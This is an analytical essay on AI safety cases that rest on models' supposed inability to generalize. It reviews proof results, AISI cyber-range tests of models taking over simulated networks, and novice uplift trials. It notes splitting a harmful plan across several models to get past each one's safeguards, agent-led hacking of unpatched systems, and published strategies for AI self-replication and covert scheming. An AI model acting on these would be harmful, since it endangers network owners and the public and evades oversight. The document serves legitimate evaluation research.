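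The claim that models can handle only tasks close to their training examples is harder to judge, because nobody fixed a measure of closeness beforehand. Gowers's list of hints is a promising measure. By that measure, the unit distance proof may have been quite close to existing knowledge, and a defender of the claim could say that models can solve only problems a few hints away from what is known. But then "close" includes a problem that specialists failed to solve for 80 years. Wood suggests that people may have missed that answer for lack of attention, but that can't be why they failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

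The next limit in the earlier table was that models can combine known parts only at familiar lengths. Williams thinks the proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Length alone can mislead, as the river-crossing puzzles showed, and a 76,000-line version appeared five days later. Still, every line of the longer version had to be right. If Claude had made one mistake per million lines on average, with no way to catch them, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. The checker made a proof of this length possible, so the limit fails for a model that works with a checker, but the proof is little evidence about a model that works without one.

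The results don't show that models can invent new techniques. A chain of √X theta lifts counts as new if the list of known techniques contains only single lifts or short chains, but as a recombination if the list contains theta lifts in general. Nobody wrote such a list before the proof appeared. A developer could still claim that models only recombine known techniques, but this claim doesn't rule out that models can prove some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

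### Tasks without a quick check

The theorems themselves are not dangerous. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. The important question for a safety case is whether a model that can find such proofs can also find harmful plans. Answers are easier to check in mathematics than in most harmful activities.

Automatic checking supplies rewards during training, and during use it lets a system keep trying however many times it fails. Scientific American reported that Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis in August after trying 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 other copies of Claude vetting the ideas.

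In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Williams similarly raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

A made-up example shows how much a reliable check matters. Suppose that one in a hundred of a model's plans would work. With a perfect checker, the model can keep producing plans until one passes, and that plan will work. Now suppose the only check is the model's own judgment, which passes 90 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, nine of the ten good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones would pass, so only one in twelve of the plans that pass would work.

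Outside mathematics, finding out which approach works can be slow and expensive. A failed proof uses some computing time, but a failed laboratory procedure may use up weeks of work and scarce materials. A failed attempt to deceive someone may put that person on guard, making a second attempt harder. Mathematical success is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out a long plan against people who react to it, or in a laboratory where much of the knowledge comes from trial and error.

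Checking does not explain all the mathematical successes, though. OpenAI says it had not built the unit distance model into a system for searching through proof strategies. Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that the model went quickly through a wide range of ideas and then pursued the right one methodically. So it could pick out a promising idea before it had a complete proof. Training on problems with checkable answers probably improved this ability, but whether the ability extends to fields without such training is an open question.

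A developer might replace the interpolation claim with a claim about feedback, and argue that models can't develop plans that are slow or expensive to test. The new claim fits the evidence better, but it gives less protection than a limit on what models can think of. The model could still propose the plan, and a person with a laboratory or a group of accomplices could test it. In the example above, someone who tried twelve approved plans would have about a 65 percent chance that at least one worked, if the outcomes were independent.

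The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A good simulator makes some physical plans at least partly testable. A developer whose safety case relies on feedback being slow would therefore have to show that no adequate simulator exists for the harm in question. Software is already largely testable, since a program that exploits a security flaw either works or doesn't.

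## What do tests of long cyber operations show?

Hacking is one of the few fields where evaluators can test directly whether a model can combine its skills into a long operation. They can build a network, give the model a goal inside it, and see how far it gets. Developers who doubt that a model can assemble an attack, and critics who disagree with them, can therefore cite these tests instead of arguing from letter puzzles or theorems.

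### Single exercises and whole networks

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber inability arguments includes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string. These exercises test skills one at a time. On a cyber range, a model has to move through a simulated network of many machines to reach a distant goal, and each step depends on what it gained in earlier ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both kinds of test. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete cyber tasks for beginners. No model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

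AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models could use such skills in sequence. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey to a complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. At a success rate of 3 in 10, someone who made five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

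Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on computer systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When a model fails at an early step of a long operation, the test doesn't measure how well it would have handled the later ones.

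A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview soon succeeded. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Each checkpoint had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the newer one's better result could be luck. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower matters more for a safety case, because a single success is enough to refute a claim that a model can't do something.

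*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by August, a few closed models were no longer the only ones that could break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards to downloaded copies.

### After the first break-in

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the controlled composition experiments with real software. They started with 239 prepared environments, each with a publicly known security flaw. Their system recorded what an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and what the attacker gains by doing so. It then joined the environments into networks in which an attacker has to break into three machines in turn, and kept only chains in which each break-in provides what the next one needs.

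An AI agent with a worked method for every flaw then tried each network from start to finish. The researchers discarded the networks it couldn't complete, about 38 percent. The remaining 1,148 networks, which contain 287 different chains, make up a benchmark called RangeBench. A model may well have read about each flaw during training, but it had almost certainly never seen these chains.

When Jiang and colleagues tested frontier agents on RangeBench, between 24.5 and 47 percent of the runs that got into the first machine failed to complete the rest of the path. They call this a "sustained-compromise gap". *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had similarly reported in June that the systems it tested completed a fair share of realistic tasks but struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and that their results varied a lot from run to run.

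Ordinary errors could account for the whole gap, so a developer couldn't use it alone to show that models are unable to combine their skills. Of the runs that got into the first machine, between 53 and 75.5 percent finished a chain that was new to the model. Two machines remained after the first, and an agent that breaks into each of them 73 to 87 percent of the time would produce the same figures. A better test of composition would compare these rates with how often the same agents break into each machine on its own.

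The gap may also be easy to narrow. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 annotated records of attacks on their networks, and they say these records may help train future agents. Training on whole sequences also helped most in He and colleagues' experiments.

### Zero Energy

AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, so the designers knew a solution before the test began. It left no such route in Zero Energy, its hardest range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a network whose security design has been reviewed by experts. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

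Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with access to the network but no login, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Another GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

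| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
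| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

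To deal with the better-protected services, the models "formed hypotheses [and] designed experiments to test them", according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz. They also combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can carry out a long plan only if it has read a very similar one. Nobody had written down a route through Zero Energy, and the models had to discover how parts of the network behaved before they could plan around them. It is less clear whether they invented any techniques. Zorz writes that they did, but specialists might call the same work adaptations of known methods. As with the mathematical proofs, settling this would require a list of known techniques fixed before the test.

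OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability as "Critical" at launch, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives the Critical rating to models that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI said its results support this rating for both Astra models. A developer that gives a model this rating can hardly argue in a safety case that the model is unable to do serious harm by hacking.

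### How the test networks differ from real ones

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results don't describe what ordinary users can get from the models. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so this is the right condition for testing one.

The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had none, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection software on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what the models did.

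Real defenders might well have noticed them. In March 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre described attacks by the models of the time as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* The systems in *AgentCyberRange* also left warning signs when they faced defences. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on isolated tasks. GPT-6 Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws, but the two scored almost the same on evading detection (52 and 51 percent).

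A developer could use these findings to argue that defenders would catch the model before it did much damage. But this argument depends on the victim's security team as well as the model, and many organizations have no one watching their networks at night.

A misconfigured router in Zero Energy also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so they faced a shorter problem than AISI had intended. The mistake doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, and AISI had not planted this one for the models to find.

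Zorz summarizes several other differences that AISI lists between the test and a real attack. One group of Windows security features was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal, gaining administrative control, was narrow. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services. Some of these differences made the test easier, but the absence of old, half-forgotten systems may have made it harder. AISI also thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

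Testers also differ in what they mean by "hardened." Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A developer might therefore still be able to show that a particular model can't break into the best-defended systems, but the evidence would have to come from tests on such systems. A general inability to combine steps would not explain both this failure and the success on Zero Energy.

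Epoch AI describes a broader objection, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is a reasonable warning against treating benchmark scores as forecasts of disaster. But the lack of a catastrophe could be due to safeguards, alert defenders or a shortage of capable people who wanted to cause one, so it is weak evidence that the model could not have helped them.

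### Why one model's failure is a poor guide to the next

Cooling Tower was unsolved in April, but a newer checkpoint of the same model solved it in May. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

The second jump was hard to predict from scores on isolated tasks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94 percent on simulated network attacks and 85 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on both. This modest difference may have compounded over the many steps of a long operation, so that Sol never finished and Astra always did. Zero Energy may also have required a kind of experimentation that the isolated tasks don't test. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

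AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts need. In its standard test, which allows 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could, with 80 percent reliability, complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies that tasks become almost three times as long in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies almost six times as long.

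Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They almost always solved even the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer measure their limit accurately. These trends rest on few data points. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and many of the human times are estimates.

If a later language model succeeds where an earlier one failed, the earlier failure didn't come from a limit that all language models share. This is a problem for the interpolation claim, which is supposed to describe language models in general. Writing a new safety case for each model doesn't solve that problem, though it is a good way to defend an ordinary inability argument, provided that the developer repeats the tests for every new checkpoint.

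A few failed runs are weak evidence that even the tested model can't succeed. A model with a one-in-four chance of success will fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. Ten failures therefore barely rule out a success rate that would be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

### The effect of the computing budget

A model may also fail only because the evaluators stopped it too soon. Under the limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of AISI's six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, but says that the limit understates what the models can do.

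Larger budgets also helped on the ranges. In April, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of The Last Ones as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. McFadyen and colleagues examined this more systematically, by measuring how steeply a model's score was rising when it reached the limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

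The slope is in percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and they counted a model as still improving if its slope was at least 1. By this measure, three of the five models they compared on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The threshold is low enough that a model can pass with a gain too small to matter, about a tenth of a step on average over the last 50 million tokens.

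The other two models had levelled off for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A flat curve is better evidence of inability than a rising one, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that it describes a model in only one setup. A different scaffold might make the curve rise again.

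They also found that newer models generally gain more from large budgets, because they can solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. Tests that keep a budget limit set for an older model may therefore miss much of what a newer one can do.

Zero Energy shows how much the token limit can matter. If GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost the same per token as the median run, even that run used around 20 million tokens, about eight times AISI's standard limit for shorter tasks. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed every time and looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

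Evaluators can set a more sensible limit based on what an attacker could afford. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts at a network like Zero Energy. A developer who wants to show that a model can't complete such an operation should give it at least $10,000 of computing, spread over many attempts, and report how its progress changes as the budget grows.

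## Does serious harm require a new plan at all?

The interpolation argument has a second premise, that the harm in question requires a plan that is not an interpolation of the training data. Even if models can only recombine their training data, a developer still has to show that no such recombination could cause the harm, and that the harm couldn't happen by accident.

### Ordinary actions in sensitive places

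Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. One supporting claim is that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples and found two industrial accidents.

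On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on the computers of many large organizations, sent out a routine update for Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the machines crashed because the update supplied 21 input fields to a program that expected 20. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in an automatic checker let the update through. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked. CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but not updates like this one, and it withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes.

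Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to organizations that run many critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and cut people off from healthcare and banking. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone.

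The other accident happened at the American trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The SEC (2013), which regulates US securities markets, found that the firm had left a defective function in its order software since 2005 and triggered it by installing new code incorrectly. The software no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

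Nobody needed stealth or a plan in either case. A small mistake did great damage because an automatic system repeated it thousands or millions of times. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used the accidents against a claim about stealth, but they count against premise 2 as well. (Only the CrowdStrike outage is severe by the reviewers' own definition, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties.)

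CrowdStrike and the SEC published detailed explanations of what went wrong, so a description of the general method is now available to any model trained on recent text. Both companies were arguably unlucky, though, and a model that set out to cause an outage would still have to find a mistake that gets past the checks. CrowdStrike has since fixed the one that caused its outage.

An accident requires no intention, and the interpolation claim gives more reason to expect one. If models become unreliable outside their training data, a model that writes and installs code for a large company will sometimes make mistakes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" in DeepMind's safety case meant a few teams or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products such as Android,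 Chrome and Gmail. The size of a possible accident depends much more on how widely the model is deployed than on how inventive it is.

Companies can guard against such accidents with staged releases and automatic limits. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking even a check that compared the orders leaving its software with those coming in. A developer could base a control argument on measures like these, but not an inability argument.

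### Attackers who already have a plan

Criminals often have a plan and need help only with carrying it out. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a study that drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums. Most cybercrime already relies on automated tools and ready-made components, so criminals aren't held back by a shortage of new plans. But the researchers also found that AI coding assistants mostly helped already skilled people and did little to bring in beginners.

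Researchers measure this kind of help in uplift trials, which compare people who can use a model with people who can't. The research institute RAND ran a hacking uplift trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND split 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, into two roughly equal groups, only one of which could use leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The exercises included three complete attack chains.

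Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices got the most help with the opening questions, perhaps because the models taught them the basics or kept them motivated. The models refused at least one request from half of the people who used them, so the trial may understate what models without safeguards could contribute.

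A developer could have cited this result as evidence of inability, but only for a short time. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. The people in the trial had struggled for up to eight hours with a chatbot. They had to understand its advice and then carry it out, whereas an agent does both. The models were also newer, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

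Nobody was defending the computers in these challenges, and real defenders might have stopped the agent. But Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. An attacker doesn't need a new technique to exploit an unpatched system, because its owner hasn't installed the fix for a known flaw.

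### Novices in the laboratory

It is less clear that a known plan is enough in biology, because someone has to do the work by hand. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show that a beginner could use such a model to succeed in a laboratory.

The research group Active Site ran the largest trial of that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on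 five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

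This null result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and one with ten.

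Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 12 succeeded. Most of the 48 failures do not show a lack of hands-on skill, because 31 of those people had used materials or a method that could not have worked, and the models had frequently given wrong advice. The 12 successes were 41 percent of the remaining 29 people.

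Even with the right materials, the 31 might not have done as well as the people who chose correctly, because those people may also be better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

Models already help novices a great deal with computer-based biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems and found that those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review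 that compares this study with the Active Site trial, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

None of these trials required anyone to invent a new kind of attack. The same is true of a trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, where novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. That trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the most immediate way AI could contribute to the misuse of biology is by lowering barriers for inexperienced people. If a model fails to help such people, it is probably because its advice is wrong or they can't carry it out, rather than because the plan isn't new.

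A large effect in a trial wouldn't raise the risk of a disaster by the same factor, because an attacker faces other obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Dividing the work

A scaffold can take over some of the planning by giving the model only familiar parts of a large task. Anthropic describes testing models on simulated multistage network attacks, with and without a toolkit called Incalmo. A toolkit's builders can work out the standard moves in advance, so the model only has to choose among them.

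Checks between the stages greatly reduce the planning that is left. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and a handbook lists five standard methods for each, one of which will work. There are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible sequences, but an attacker who can tell after each stage whether it worked needs at most 50 tries. The sequence that works may be one nobody has used before, yet nobody had to think of it as a whole. Testing each stage separately works only if a failed try doesn't raise the alarm and an early choice doesn't spoil the later stages.

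The work can also pass from one model to another. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another model's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. Zhang, Knight and colleagues point out that attackers might combine several models to get around each one's safeguards. If every model receives only a harmless-looking part, none has to produce the overall plan, and each may have too little information to refuse.

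### Harms that may need an invention

Premise 2 is more plausible for some other harms. A well-run organization fixes known flaws quickly, so an attacker may need a new technique to break in. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which fits this but doesn't show that it failed for lack of new techniques. An entirely new kind of weapon has no published recipe, so someone would have to invent it.

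Whether a harm requires a new plan also depends on current defences and published techniques. When defenders close a known route, fewer harms are possible without a new idea, although the old technique may still work on targets that haven't installed the fix. Once someone publishes a new technique, a harm that required an invention may no longer require one. A developer would therefore have to keep checking premise 2 even if the model never changed.

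Inventing something in a laboratory also takes good judgment about what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older Lab-Bench, tested this with 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met only 40.8 percent of the criteria. The scoring may be a little harsh, because the criteria came from what the laboratory decided, and a different choice might also have been reasonable.

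The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already knew enough to choose better. This partly supports premise 2, since the agents were worst at the part of research that new inventions depend on. But an experienced scientist could easily supply such a hint. The interpolation claim would therefore give more reassurance about a model working alone, or with a novice, than about a model working with an expert.

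Tacit knowledge is a different kind of barrier. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require, and that people learn from a mentor rather than from text. A model trained on text may be unable to teach these. But this doesn't make premise 2 true, because a novice can have a complete, well-known plan and still lack the skill to carry it out. Any protection from tacit knowledge would apply to old plans as well as new ones, even if models could invent freely. A developer should therefore argue from tacit knowledge directly and leave interpolation out.

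Researchers disagree about how strong this barrier is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can put into words much of what makes technical projects succeed. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry for a bomb, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a known virology procedure. Accurate guidance does not guarantee success in a laboratory, and very few people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. But 55 percent of the internet group grew cells successfully, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

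### How the answer changes with the threat

A developer could divide the yearly probability of a catastrophe into two parts:

P(catastrophe) ≤ K + N

K is the probability of a catastrophe through an accident or a known plan, and N is the probability of one through a new plan. Proving the interpolation claim would not lower K. It would lower N only where the model, rather than a person or a scaffold, has to supply the new plan. If the target is one in ten million, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and K is one in a million, the developer misses the target even if N is zero.

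| Threat | Who supplies the plan | Would the interpolation claim block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update or runaway program in a sensitive system | Nobody | No, and unreliability on unfamiliar tasks adds to the risk |
| Sabotage by an AI system with privileged access | The model | Only if the company has closed the known routes |
| Novice's attack on unpatched computers | Public reports, ready-made tools or an agent | No |
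| Fraud or hacking by skilled criminals | The criminals | No |
| Novice's attempt to recreate a known pathogen | Published research | No, though a lack of practical skill may |
| Attack on a fully hardened target | The model or expert attackers | Only if known techniques fail and the attackers have no new one |
| New class of weapon | The model or expert scientists | Only if known techniques are not enough and no expert has the missing idea |
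| AI system that copies itself and gathers resources | The model | Only if no published strategy would work |

A model may not need a new plan even for the last threat, where the interpolation claim looks most useful because no person supplies a plan. Safety researchers have published many strategies that an AI system might use, including Clymer and colleagues' example of a model that spreads across the internet and earns money. If a model was trained on recent text, its training data may include the same list of strategies that its red team works from. The developer would have to show that none of those strategies would succeed, which means testing whether the model can carry them out.

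## What would an argument from limited generalization have to show?

A developer can avoid many of these problems by claiming less. It can drop the claim that language models in general only interpolate, and argue that one system can't do one kind of task without which one particular harm can't happen. Call this kind of task the barrier task. The strongest version of the argument then runs:

1. This system can't do the barrier task, whatever tools and computing budget its users have.
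2. Every way of causing the harm with this system requires it to do the barrier task.
3. Both of these will stay true until a stated date, unless one of a list of events happens first.
4. So until then, the system can't cause the harm.

The barrier task might be "complete forty dependent steps with no outside check", or "supply a measured value that appears in nothing the system has read". It means the same thing in both premises, which was not true of "interpolate". To make the argument stand up, the developer needs seven things:

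1. A definition of the barrier task that outsiders can apply. Two reviewers who haven't seen the test results should sort the same tasks in the same way.
2. A record of everything the system has learned from or could read, including synthetic text, reinforcement learning tasks, the system's own rewarded attempts, and whatever users and tools can add later.
3. Evidence from people who understand the harm that every route to it includes the barrier task, and that no person, program or other model could do that task instead.
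4. A theory that has correctly predicted the system's failures in advance, on tasks that its supporters did not choose.
5. Tests in which evaluators tried hard to make the system succeed, with fine-tuning, good scaffolds and as much computing as an attacker could buy.
6. A margin, so that a modest improvement would not overturn the result.
7. An expiry date, and a list of events that void the case earlier.

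An ordinary inability argument needs much of this too. An argument from limited generalization also needs the record of the data and the tested theory, because it has to cover tasks that nobody has tried.

The record is hard to complete because a system can also learn while people use it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system with some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the missing ones from its prompt. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps training on its conversations and, after hundreds of exchanges with biology professors, works out steps it had been missing. A company that builds on another firm's model is in a worse position. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the firm may change the model without notice, so the company can't be sure which system its safety case describes.

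### Predicting failures in advance

A theory that supports a safety case has to predict failures, not just explain them afterwards. The most developed attempt to predict a model's success on individual questions is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. They wrote rubrics that rate a question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained a simple predictor that uses the ratings to estimate whether the model will answer correctly.

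Two of the scales are useful for testing an interpolation theory. One rates how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorized the answer to a common one. The other rates how much work a question takes. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, although both require the same skill. A developer could use these scales to find pairs of equally long and demanding tasks in which only one task is unusual. A model limited by unfamiliarity should fail mainly on the unusual tasks, while a model that just makes occasional mistakes should do about equally well on both.

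Zhou and colleagues score the predictors by the probability that a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average across models was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score for the older GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Reasoning models became harder to predict on new benchmarks, and today's frontier systems are reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think the main causes are gaps in the range of tasks and a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models, so better data might help. They also had few tests of agents.

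Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. That would be very useful to a company choosing a model for a job. But about one prediction in eight would still be wrong, and a safety case needs its predictions of failure to be right almost every time.

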